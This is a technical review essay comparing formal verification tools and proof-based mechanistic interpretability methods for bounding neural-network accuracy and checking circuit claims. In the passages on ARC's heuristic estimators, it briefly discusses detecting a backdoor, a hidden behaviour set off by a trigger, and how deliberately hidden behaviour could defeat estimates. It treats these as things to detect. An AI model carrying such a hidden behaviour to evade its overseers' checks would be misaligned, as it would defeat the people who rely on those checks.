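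Gross and colleagues say in their main text that assuming the worst about the separate remainders gives a trivial bound. Their figures support this for the Frobenius norms, but they call the allowance of 43 "still usable", and the factor-by-factor row-diff proofs still give accuracy bounds of around 0.3. Whether the bound is trivial therefore depends on how the proof measures the remainders and on their size.

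The researchers also replaced the entries of the four remainders with random numbers of similar size. Over 100 trials, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, so random errors cancel about as thoroughly as the real ones. The real figure of 1.85 is still about four standard deviations higher, which suggests the remainders contain some structure. The errors tend to be larger for larger tokens. Gross and colleagues suspect that training leaves this uncorrected because large maximum values usually have more space below them.

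The researchers know of no way to prove, without multiplying the matrices, that the approximation errors cancel. They speculate that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across layers.

### The same growth in verifiers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) makes the same mistake when it removes the minus signs from a weight matrix. For example, a network with no ReLUs whose layers apply N, P, N and P in turn returns its inputs unchanged. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, both outputs do too, but IBP only bounds the first output between −41 and 41.

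Linear bound propagation is exact on this example because it keeps the signs and loses tightness only where it relaxes a nonlinear function. The token attention matrix has no nonlinearity between its four factors. The proof loses tightness there because its author chose to save computation.

A verifier can tighten its relaxations by splitting a region into cases. This doesn't work as well for the remainder of an explanation, which consists of the fixed weights the explanation leaves out. Dividing the inputs more finely doesn't shrink the remainder unless it is calculated separately for each group, which is the work the proof was meant to avoid. Finding more structure in the remainder would also help, but so far that has required a researcher.

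### A layer of neurons as numerical integration

Unlike the largest-of-four models, most transformers follow each attention layer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ReLU or similar neurons. An explanation that treats the MLP as a black box leaves out a great deal. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to explain an MLP.

Their transformers add two numbers modulo 59, like hours on a 59-hour clock, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each model has one layer, constant attention and 512 ReLU neurons, and represents each token as a list of 128 numbers. The researchers trained 151 models with different random seeds until each one gave the right answer for all 3,481 possible input pairs.

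Earlier work had found that such models place each number on a circle and that the MLP doubles the angle of the result, but researchers had established the doubling by running every input. Yip and colleagues looked for the reason in the weights. For a given frequency k, write θ for the angle of the sum a + b, which is 2πk(a + b)/59, and γ for the angle of a candidate answer c, which is 2πkc/59. Each neuron has a phase φ, and apart from a scale factor it adds roughly

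ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) × cos(γ + 2φ)

to the logit for c. The phase in the neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the phase in its input weights. The phases of the neurons that share a frequency are also spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all phases:

∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(θ − γ)

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as one of the rectangles that a numerical method adds up to estimate the area under the curve.

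This picture allows a proof to bound the MLP's error for every input at once. Yip and colleagues write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2 and handle the two terms separately. The first term is linear, and its integral is zero. For the second, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within each strip the curve differs from the neuron's value by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. The sum of these limits doesn't depend on a, b or c, and computing it takes one pass through the neurons.

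If 128 neurons shared a frequency and had perfectly even phases, the method would give an error bound of 2π²/128, or 0.15. The average integral is about 0.85 in size, so this is a relative error of 18%. The main model's phases are uneven, so its bounds are looser.

| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

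A limit below 1 is informative, because guessing that the integral was always zero would give a relative error of 1. But the proved limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The method adds up the strips' possible errors as if they all had the same sign. The errors actually cancel in part, because the curve lies above the neuron's value on one side of a strip and below it on the other, and a crowded stretch of the circle partly offsets a sparse one. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, so even this single layer presents the same difficulty as the attention matrix.

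The computation needed for the error bound grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, here 512 + 59. The computation needed to run the MLP on every pair grows with the number of pairs times the number of neurons times the length of the token lists. The paper gives these growth rates but doesn't compare running times.

The researchers calculated bounds for the 100 models, out of 151, in which every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those 100 models had 358 frequencies in total. For 295 of those frequencies, all the measured integration errors were below 0.1. Almost all of the proved bounds for these 295 were below the zero-guess baseline, and the median bound was 47% of it.

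The calculation leaves out several smaller contributions, including the path that bypasses the MLP and the neurons' weaker frequencies, so its results are not bounds on accuracy. Yip and colleagues list a bound that accounts for every term as future work.

Part of what the explanation left out, each neuron's second-largest frequency, turned out to matter. According to the integral, the logits should also shrink by a factor that depends on a − b and is close to zero for some pairs. But the model's logits fit a formula without this factor better than one with it, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. This is because the second-largest frequency, which is almost always twice the main one, raises the right answer's logit for the pairs where the main frequency is weak. A proof that treated this component as worst-case noise would have counted a useful correction as a possible source of error.

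### Using bounds to compare rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, bounded the accuracy of networks that contain ReLU neurons. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer. Each network takes two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to name the rearrangement that has the same effect as performing both in order. There are 14,400 possible inputs.

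Researchers had already proposed two explanations of such networks. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets and use these to favour some answers over others. Wu and colleagues found that these explanations described individual neurons correctly but didn't establish how the neurons work together.

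In the paper's own explanation, the network uses a small set of points that each rearrangement permutes. In the simplest case, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each rearrangement permutes them just as it permutes the five objects. The neurons cover all 25 ordered pairs of points, including each point paired with itself.

This arrangement makes the network symmetrical. A network for ordinary addition would have a similar symmetry if its score for each answer depended only on how far that answer was from the true sum. The right answer would then outscore the others by the same margin for 2 + 3 as for 10 + 20, so a single run would show whether the network is correct on every input.

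The proof uses the symmetry as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once to find how far the right answer leads every wrong one.
3. For each input, it bounds how much the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the input as correct if the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the idealised lead is 5 and the differences could remove at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could remove 6, the proof counts the network's answer as wrong, even though it may be correct.

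The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every input took 2.20 seconds. In theory the gap widens with the number of rearrangements, because the computation needed grows with the cube of that number for the exhaustive run and with its square for the proof.

For 45% of the networks, the proof gave an accuracy bound of at least 95%. The average over all 100 was 50.4%, because the bound was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found that many of the failed cases were networks that did not fit the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. In others, a quantity that should have been constant varied from pair to pair. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

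The proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its idealised networks did favour the right answers, but the allowance for their differences from the real networks was always larger than the margin by which they favoured those answers. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices, and they may have assumed a worse case than necessary at some step. They also wrote both proofs, so a supporter of the coset explanation might find a better proof.

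A good bound is stronger evidence for an explanation than an intervention experiment, because a false explanation cannot produce a false bound. Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account by changing the network's internal values and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. The interventions therefore could not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

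These networks have only one hidden layer, which limits how far errors can compound. The proof compares the real and idealised networks across a single set of ReLUs. With more layers, the differences at one layer would feed into the next.

### Estimating the remainder instead of bounding it

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with guarantees about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing this idea and explains why in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

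ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. A proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. It must in effect show that the part of the network that the explanation leaves out has no harmful structure, and mathematicians often cannot prove statements of this kind. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nearly everyone expects it.

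An argument that treats a number's digits as if they were random is an example of what ARC calls a heuristic explanation. Such an explanation takes account of whatever structure people have pointed out, assumes that no other structure exists, and produces a best guess, which changes if someone finds more structure. Interpretability researchers already reason this way when they study the connection between two neurons and assume that no third neuron cancels its effect.

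Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 7 ahead of a wrong one, and 100 unexplained terms could each move the lead by 0.2 in either direction. Together they could reduce the lead by 20, so a proof fails. If their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √100, or 2. The lead of 7 is 3.5 standard deviations above zero, so the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 4,000.

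The estimate depends on the assumption that the 100 terms are independent. If they share a cause and all turn negative on certain inputs, the network can fail on those inputs far more often than estimated. The attention remainder is a mild example. Treating its four factors as random would predict a largest difference of about 1.3, but the actual largest difference is 1.85. That error would hardly matter there, but a deliberately hidden behaviour could violate the assumption much more seriously.

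Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, drafted a heuristic estimator for the same largest-of-k models. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates are much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are. But the estimator is not sound, because an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

This is a modest gain for average accuracy alone, since running the model on a random sample also gives a close estimate. The method may help more with rare failures. A sample of 1,000 inputs would probably miss a failure that happens once in 4,000 inputs, but reasoning from the weights could still estimate its probability. ARC's stated aim is to check that a network won't behave dangerously in situations nobody has foreseen. Its results on the largest-of-k models concern overall accuracy, so they don't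 yet test the method on that harder problem.

### Scoring an explanation by the surprise that remains

A heuristic estimate has no proof whose length could indicate how much the explanation achieves. ARC proposes a different score, surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising a behaviour remains after someone has explained it. One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. The score has two parts:

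total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first part counts the facts about the network that the explanation has to assume without a reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if everything else were random. They correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Both are in bits, so they can be added, and the sum offers a way to choose between a long explanation with an accurate result and a short one with a poor result, a choice that compact proofs don't settle.

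ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit takes eight true-or-false inputs and returns "true" for all 256 combinations. The table shows how the score changes as the explanation improves.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
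| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is treated as a coin toss that came up "true", which is one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three-quarters of the time, so noticing that the last gate is an OR gate reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, per output. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe and at first reduces the total surprise by barely more than that. It becomes useful only with the final observation that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, so the last gate always receives one "true" input.

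Only the last of the three explanations is also a proof. The first two still receive a score, whereas a compact proof based on the same partial knowledge might give no useful bound. The score can also show when to stop looking for patterns. Someone built this circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other half its opposite, so no further pattern should exist except by accident.

For neural networks, ARC plans to write a general explanation with adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to find the values that minimise total surprise. It expects to do this while the network is training, so that the explanation can account for whatever training puts there, including a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). In a circuit, the bits of surprise are easy to count because each gate is either AND or OR. For a trained network, someone must first decide what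 counts as random weights or random activations, and a different default could change which explanation scores best.

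## Comparing the two routes on one problem

The largest-of-four transformers have 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the cubic proof gives an average lower bound of 95.31% on their accuracy. A verifier could try to prove the same claim, since Kaulen and colleagues list transformers among the networks that α,β-CROWN's bound-propagation library supports. There seems to be no published experiment that runs both methods on one model, so the comparison below is based on what each would have to do. Its small examples use invented numbers.

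### The accuracy claim as a set of queries

A verifier proves statements about regions, so someone first has to divide the sequences into groups and state a property for each. One natural choice is to group them by their largest token m, which determines the right answer, and their last token. This gives 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 groups. The property for each group is that m gets the highest logit on every sequence in it.

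If the last token is also the largest token, m, the other three can take any value from 0 to m, so the group has (m + 1)³ sequences. Otherwise at least one of the other three must equal m, so the group has (m + 1)³ − m³ sequences. Dividing the total size of the proved groups by 64⁴ gives a lower bound on accuracy.

Tokens are discrete, but verifiers work with continuous regions, so the queries can use a relaxation. Each position that the group leaves open may hold any point in the convex hull of the embeddings of tokens 0 to m, which is the smallest convex region that contains those lists of 32 numbers. If the last token isn't the largest, the query needs three such regions, one for each position where the largest token could be. The competition's format describes only boxes, and a box around the hull would contain even more points.

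Fixing the last token makes attention easier to handle. The model computes its query from that token, so the query is constant within a group and each attention score is a linear function of one embedding. The verifier still has to bound the softmax and the products of attention weights and outputs.

### What the relaxation loses in attention

Suppose the first token is 40, the last is 10, and the two between them can vary. As in the trained models, the attention score rises by 1.24 for each unit of token value. The wrong answer, 38, scores 20 below the correct answer, 40, if the model attends only to 40, and 20 above it if the model attends only to 38. Attending to other tokens gives neither answer an advantage.

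The worst real sequence has 39 in both open positions. These tokens draw attention away from the 40, and the wrong answer's lead is −12.7. The hull also contains a mix of 80% of the embedding of 39 and 20% of the embedding of 38, and putting this point in both positions gives a lead of −12.5. No token has that embedding, but including it weakens the bound by less than 0.2.

The verifier loses much more if it bounds attention weights and outputs separately. When both open positions hold 40, each of the first three positions gets a third of the attention. The weight on the first position can therefore be as low as 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for the open positions. Each of those could hold 38, so the bound on the lead becomes

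−20 × 1/3 + 20 × 2/3 = 6.7

This bound is positive, so the proof fails. The bound combines the attention 40 receives with the output 38 produces. Linear bounds would keep some of the connection between attention and output, but the scores in this group can differ by about 50, and no straight line stays close to an exponential over that range.

The verifier would have to split the group, for example by treating open tokens above 35 separately from smaller ones. Splitting would also reduce how much the model's real mistakes lower the accuracy bound. The models fail on about 13,400 sequences on average, and a single failure makes the property false for its whole group. A failure in the largest group, which contains 262,144 sequences, would lower the bound by 1.6 percentage points. If the verifier kept splitting, it would eventually check each sequence individually, which amounts to the exhaustive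 run.

### The cubic proof as a relaxation designed by hand

The cubic proof also enlarges the set of inputs. Gross and colleagues define a relaxed sequence as an ordinary sequence with one chosen position. When adding up the position effects, the calculation gives that position all the weight, but it uses the ordinary attention weights for the tokens. No real input is weighted this way, but the worst relaxed sequence is at least as bad as the worst real one.

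A typical optimiser searches for the worst case while it runs. Gross and colleagues say they "optimize by hand" instead. Their theorem narrows the worst case to a short list of candidates, so the program only has to insert the model's weights and check each one.

This relaxation keeps each token's attention together with its own output, a connection that separate bounds lose. It treats position effects crudely because the researchers had found that these effects are small. They therefore used their knowledge of how the model worked to decide where the proof could be loose. The convexity theorem, however, depends only on the architecture.

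For four numbers, a verifier is of little practical use. The exhaustive run takes about a minute, so to match it the verifier would have to average 29 milliseconds on each of its 2,080 queries, one per group. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, it could take up to 58 hours.

Longer sequences would be a more interesting test. With twenty numbers, the exhaustive run is infeasible. There are still only 2,080 pairs of largest and last tokens, but each region has 18 or 19 open positions, so a general verifier might need an enormous number of splits. The cubic proof gives an average bound of 88.4% at that length. It also gives 88.2% for the largest transformers in the study, which have about 12,600 weights and choose among ten numbers from 0 to 127.

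### What a mechanism-based proof would need for images

Conversely, to prove an image classifier's accuracy from an explanation of how it works, a researcher would need a formal description of the input distribution and an explanation that covers most of the network.

The input distribution for the largest-of-four task can be stated in one sentence. For photographs, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, write that a formal characterisation of the meaningful inputs generally doesn't exist. Researchers have proposed substitutes. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines global robustness through a generative model, which produces images from random numbers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs.

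A substitute of this kind makes the theorem precise, but the theorem is then about the images the substitute produces. If the substitute is a neural network, the proof has to account for two networks. The researcher could instead define the distribution as a fixed test set of 10,000 images. Running the classifier on all of them would give its exact accuracy, so a shorter proof would have little practical value.

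Gross and colleagues point out that a computer can in principle calculate an expected score even over infinitely many inputs, if the input space is compact (which, for lists of numbers, means closed and bounded) and the distribution has a computable density. But nobody can write down that density for natural photographs.

The second requirement is just as far from being met. No published explanation covers most of a large image classifier, and a proof would have to assume the worst case for the parts left unexplained. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, and say the answer depends largely on whether interpretability can scale.

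### From local certificates to a global number

A verifier can still help to establish a number for the whole distribution, because drawing random images doesn't require a formula for them. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Suppose a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 random test images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample of n independent draws is likely to overstate the true share:

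Probability(sample share − true share ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20 / (2n)), which is 0.039 for n = 1,000. With 95% confidence, the certified accuracy over the whole distribution is therefore at least 56.1%. Hoeffding's inequality is slightly loose here, and an exact binomial calculation gives a lower bound of about 57%.

Each of the 600 certificates is a theorem about one region, but the 56.1% is a statistical lower bound. This sampling procedure gives a false bound at most one time in 20, provided the images are independent draws from the distribution of interest and were not used to train or select the network. Timeouts count as uncertified, so they lower the bound without making it invalid. In Kaulen's run on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% for one network. If those images count as a random sample, the same formula gives a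 lower bound of 59.1%.

Sampling can also estimate ordinary accuracy without a verifier. With 10,000 random inputs, the true accuracy is at least the observed value minus 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If a largest-of-four model got 99.92% of such a sample right, its lower bound would be 98.7%, which is tighter than the cubic proof's 95.31%. Running the sample would take a small fraction of a second.

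The proof's bound is certain, whereas an estimate from sampling has a one-in-20 chance of being wrong and depends on a fair sample. The proof also shows which sequences it covers, so a researcher can recalculate the bound for a different distribution without running the model again.

Proof has a larger potential advantage for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on less than one in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million random inputs without a failure. Li and colleagues, who use probabilistic programs, reduce the number of inputs needed with multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event through a chain of more common ones. For example, six steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a probability of one in a million. The result is still statistical, whereas a complete proof could rule such failures out. An accuracy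 bound of 95.31% does not rule them out.

A local certificate covers every permitted change to one image, including the most harmful one, which random sampling would probably miss. Neither proof nor sampling can show that the stated property is the one that matters in practice.

### Automated proofs of wider claims

Some verifiers aim to prove global robustness, meaning that small changes to any input in a space have limited effects. A classifier can't keep its decision under small changes to every input, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary between two answers. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore consider only inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, which they define as the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

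Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when x is positive, with confidence x, and an attacker can change x by less than 0.1. The attacker can reverse the answer at x = 0.05, but not at x = 0.1 or above, so 0.1 is the lowest confidence that guarantees a stable "yes".

Their program, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper limits on this minimum for image classifiers. The lower limit comes from an actual input whose answer changes, and the upper limit comes from a proof over all possible images, including meaningless noise. VHAGaR uses a mixed-integer solver and runs attacks to narrow the search. On fully connected and convolutional classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the average gap between the two limits after three hours was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier.

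One test of VHAGaR concerned a black 3 × 3 square placed in the middle of an image that an MNIST network classifies as a 2. VHAGaR calculated exactly how confident the network must be in that answer for the square never to change it to a 3. The sampling methods gave a threshold about three times too low, so anyone relying on them would have trusted classifications that the square could change.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a different definition, which requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to produce values of a chosen output that differ by at most δ. Their program, SABRE, compares two copies of the network neuron by neuron. If the inputs to a ReLU differ by Δ between the copies, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and Δ.

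SABRE splits on the sign of Δ instead of the sign of one copy's input. In the paper's small example, an ordinary split bounded the output difference to [−0.15, 0.15], while a split on Δ bounded it to [−0.067, 0.15]. Knowing the sign of Δ doesn't make either ReLU linear, so the method is incomplete.

| Network | Neurons | Queries | Settled without splits | Settled with SABRE's splits | Time limit |
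|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 7 minutes |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 10 minutes |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 30 minutes to 2 hours |

In total, SABRE and the method it builds on settled 319 of the 817 queries, or 39%. Only the ACAS Xu queries cover the network's whole operating range. For the image networks, both inputs must stay close to a chosen image, within at most 12/256 of the pixel range on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so calling these queries "global" overstates their scope. On CIFAR-10, splitting on individual neurons settled up to 31 additional queries, compared with SABRE's 23.

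Preimage approximation comes closer to a performance bound. The preimage of an output property is the set of inputs for which the property holds. *PREMAP* (2024) introduced a method that approximates this set with linear bounds and splits. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1 in the earlier network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the property y ≥ 0.25 holds from x = 0.25 upward, or on 37.5% of the range.

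1. With no splits, the best linear lower bound is y ≥ 0.75x − 0.25. It proves the property for x ≥ 2/3, which is 16.7% of the range.
2. After a split at x = 0, the bound on the positive side is y ≥ 0.5x. It proves the property for x ≥ 0.5, or 25% of the range.
3. After another split at x = 0.5, both neurons are linear in every case, and the method finds the full 37.5%.

The user can stop at any stage and still have a valid set of proved inputs. If the region covers all inputs and the property is that the answer is correct, the set's share of the region is a lower bound on accuracy for uniformly distributed inputs. When the input has many dimensions, however, the program calculates volumes from random samples, so the share is a statistical estimate, even though every input in the set satisfies the property.

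Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* that the original program could handle only fully connected networks with a moderate number of inputs. Their successor, PREMAP2, also handles convolutional networks and non-uniform distributions, and it gives confidence intervals for the volumes. It can estimate how many of the possible patterns in a small patch, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, leave the classification unchanged. On the harder patch problems, PREMAP2 finished about three times as many cases within the time limit as its predecessor. These results apply to patches on particular images, so they don't give a classifier's accuracy over photographs in general.

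### Does a short proof require understanding?

Gross told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete", meaning that anyone who can find them must in effect have understood the network.

This conflicts with what verifiers have achieved if it is meant as a claim about all proofs. Ladner and colleagues' results for the 2026 competition include 18 proofs by α,β-CROWN about a network with 138 million parameters, and nobody had to explain how that network worked. Even a proof with 100,000 cases is short compared with checking every input separately, because a region of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs. Some of the proofs for small controllers cover the entire input space.

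A narrower claim is more plausible, that the verifiers succeed only under conditions that make understanding unnecessary. The input region may be so small that most neurons behave linearly, the network may have only a few inputs, or its training may have made it easy to bound. None of these conditions holds for a global accuracy bound on an ordinarily trained network with many inputs, and the competition results include no such bound.

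The broad claim becomes true by definition if a verifier's list of splits and slopes counts as understanding. The boundary between verification and understanding is hard to draw anyway. Gross described earlier verification as interval propagation and case analysis, yet his own proofs also divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each. He first decides how fast the computation may grow, for instance with the cube of the number of tokens, and then looks for the most useful cases within that limit. A verifier's branching rule chooses cases by estimating how much each split would tighten the bound.

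The twenty-number task would be a fair test of the narrower claim. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes on this task. If a general verifier reached a similar bound in similar time, without a relaxation written for this architecture, the claim would be false for this task. A verifier running out of time would be some evidence for the claim, although a better verifier might still succeed.

### The methods side by side

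The "largest model" column gives the largest example discussed so far, which may not be the largest possible.

| Method | Claim | Input region | Largest model | Human labour | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local verification | The decision stays the same | A small region around one input | 138 million weights | Writing the query and choosing settings | Seconds to hours per query | Too many cases, so the query times out |
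| Verification over a full input range | A safety or robustness condition holds everywhere | All inputs within stated limits | 13,000 weights for ACAS Xu; also MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | Stating a condition that makes sense for every input | Minutes to hours per query | Timeout, or a counterexample that could never occur in use |
| Preimage approximation | At least a certain share of a region has the property | A box, or one image with a variable patch | Convolutional image classifiers | Stating the region and the property | Grows with the number of splits | The proved share is far below the true one |
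| Certified accuracy from a sample | At least a certain share of inputs is correct and robust, with stated confidence | Small regions around inputs from the sampled distribution | CIFAR-10 classifiers | Collecting and labelling a random sample | One query per sampled input | Undecided queries lower the result |
| Plain sampling | Accuracy is at least a certain value, with stated confidence | The sampled distribution | Any model that someone can run | Collecting and labelling a random sample | One run per sampled input | Rare failures don't appear in the sample |
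| Mechanism-based proof | The average score is at least b | Every input of a formally defined task | 12,600 weights for a transformer | Reverse-engineering the network and designing the proof | 34 million operations for the cubic proof with four numbers, plus the time spent on research | Worst-case allowances for the unexplained parts make the bound loose |

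## Using a verifier to check claims about circuits

A circuit can pass every patching test and still fail on an input near a tested one. The earlier examples used the network y = A − B, with A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(x − 0.5). Suppose someone claims that A alone is the circuit and replaces B with zero. The circuit and the network give identical outputs at x = −0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, but at x = 0.7 the circuit gives 0.7 and the network gives 0.5.

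A verifier can check a claim about a circuit for every input in a region. Three systems published in 2026 use verifiers or related solvers in this way on the inside of a network. A person or a search procedure proposes the claim, and the solver tries to prove it.

### Comparing a circuit with the whole network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the comparison into an ordinary verification query. They copy the network, set every component outside the circuit to a fixed value such as zero in the copy, and connect the copy and the original to the same input. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that

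|network's output − circuit's output| ≤ δ

for every input within a distance ε of the given ones, where δ is a chosen tolerance.

The shared input makes the bound much tighter. For x from 0.3 to 0.5, the example network and the circuit A both give outputs from 0.3 to 0.5. If the verifier bounded them separately, it could only prove that they differ by at most 0.2. With a shared input, both outputs equal the same x, so they cancel and the verifier proves a difference of zero. On the larger region from 0.1 to 0.7, the true difference reaches 0.2, so the claim is false for a tolerance of 0.1.

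The same query can also find a circuit. A greedy procedure starts with the whole network and works backward from the last layer, trying to remove one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches the network. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a sampling version, which accepts a removal if the outputs match on the given images themselves.

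They tested both versions on four image networks, using about 100 sets of three test images for each. One of them, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway. The other three are classifiers, and each of their sets contains images of a single class. The table gives average sizes and times. "Holds" is the share of sampled circuits that matched the network over the whole region, excluding the 1% to 5% of cases where the verifier timed out.

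| Task | Components | Radius ε | Sampled: size | Sampled: seconds | Sampled: holds | Proved: size | Proved: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 0.23 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 0.31 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 0.11 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet runway images | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

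All the proved circuits held over their regions, which was guaranteed because the same query was used to check each removal and the final circuit. The high failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative, as is the small number of extra components needed to prevent it. The proved circuits are 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones. On MNIST, they contain on average about four neurons that the sampled circuits lack, and lack fewer than one that the sampled circuits contain. Requiring a proof therefore mostly adds components to the circuit that sampling finds.

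On CIFAR-10, the proved version takes about 13,000 times as long as the sampling version. But the sampling version is a weak baseline, since it checks only three images and no other points in the region. Adding an attack before each removal might avoid many of its failures in far less time than the proved version takes, although it could not prove that none remained.

### What the match leaves out

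The main experiments on classifiers compare the network and the circuit only on the logit of the correct class. Suppose the network assigns a logit of 8 to the correct class and 7 to a wrong one, while the circuit assigns them 7 and 9. The correct class's logit differs by only 1, within the tolerance of 2 used for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the circuit picks the wrong class.

Hadad and colleagues also tried stricter comparisons on MNIST. When they required every logit of the circuit to stay within 4 of the network's, the proved circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.1 of the 34 neurons, too many to show much about which parts of the network matter.

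Larger regions have the same effect. At a radius of 0.05, the proved MNIST circuits contain 28.8 neurons on average, and at 0.01 the TaxiNet circuits contain 7.9 of the 8 filters. Keeping the circuits small required using small regions around three images at a time. Different images of the same class can produce different circuits, so none of these certificates identifies a circuit for recognising, say, the digit 7.

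The certificate also doesn't explain what the circuit computes. It proves that one set of components can replace the network on inputs near certain images, but a person still has to work out how those components produce the answer.

### Replacement values from nearby images

Setting components to zero may put the network in a state that no real input produces. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property, patching robustness. For this property, the components outside the circuit can be set to any values they take when the network runs on an image in a given region.

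The query again uses two copies of the network. The first runs only the circuit on the original image x. The second runs the whole network on another image z, which can be any image in the region, and its values replace those of the first copy's components outside the circuit. The verifier must prove that, for every z, the circuit's output on x stays close to the whole network's output on x.

For comparison, the researchers also found circuits by the usual methods, which replace the components outside the circuit with zeros or their average values. The table shows how many of those circuits passed the new test.

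| Task | Zero-patched circuits that pass | Mean-patched circuits that pass | Size with zero patching | Size when proved | Seconds when proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 17.0 | 715 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 34.3 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 176 |

The CIFAR-10 result is the weakest. The circuits keep about 65 of the 72 filters, and the percentages leave out the 31% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

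On MNIST and TaxiNet, the proved circuits are smaller than the zero-patched ones, even though their guarantee is stronger. This is because the replacement values come from images very close to the original. In the example network at x = 0.8, the output is 0.5, but circuit A with B set to zero gives 0.8. If B's value instead comes from some z between 0.7 and 0.9, B lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the output lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The circuit then passes with a tolerance of 0.1, but only because B stays within 0.1 of its original value of 0.3.

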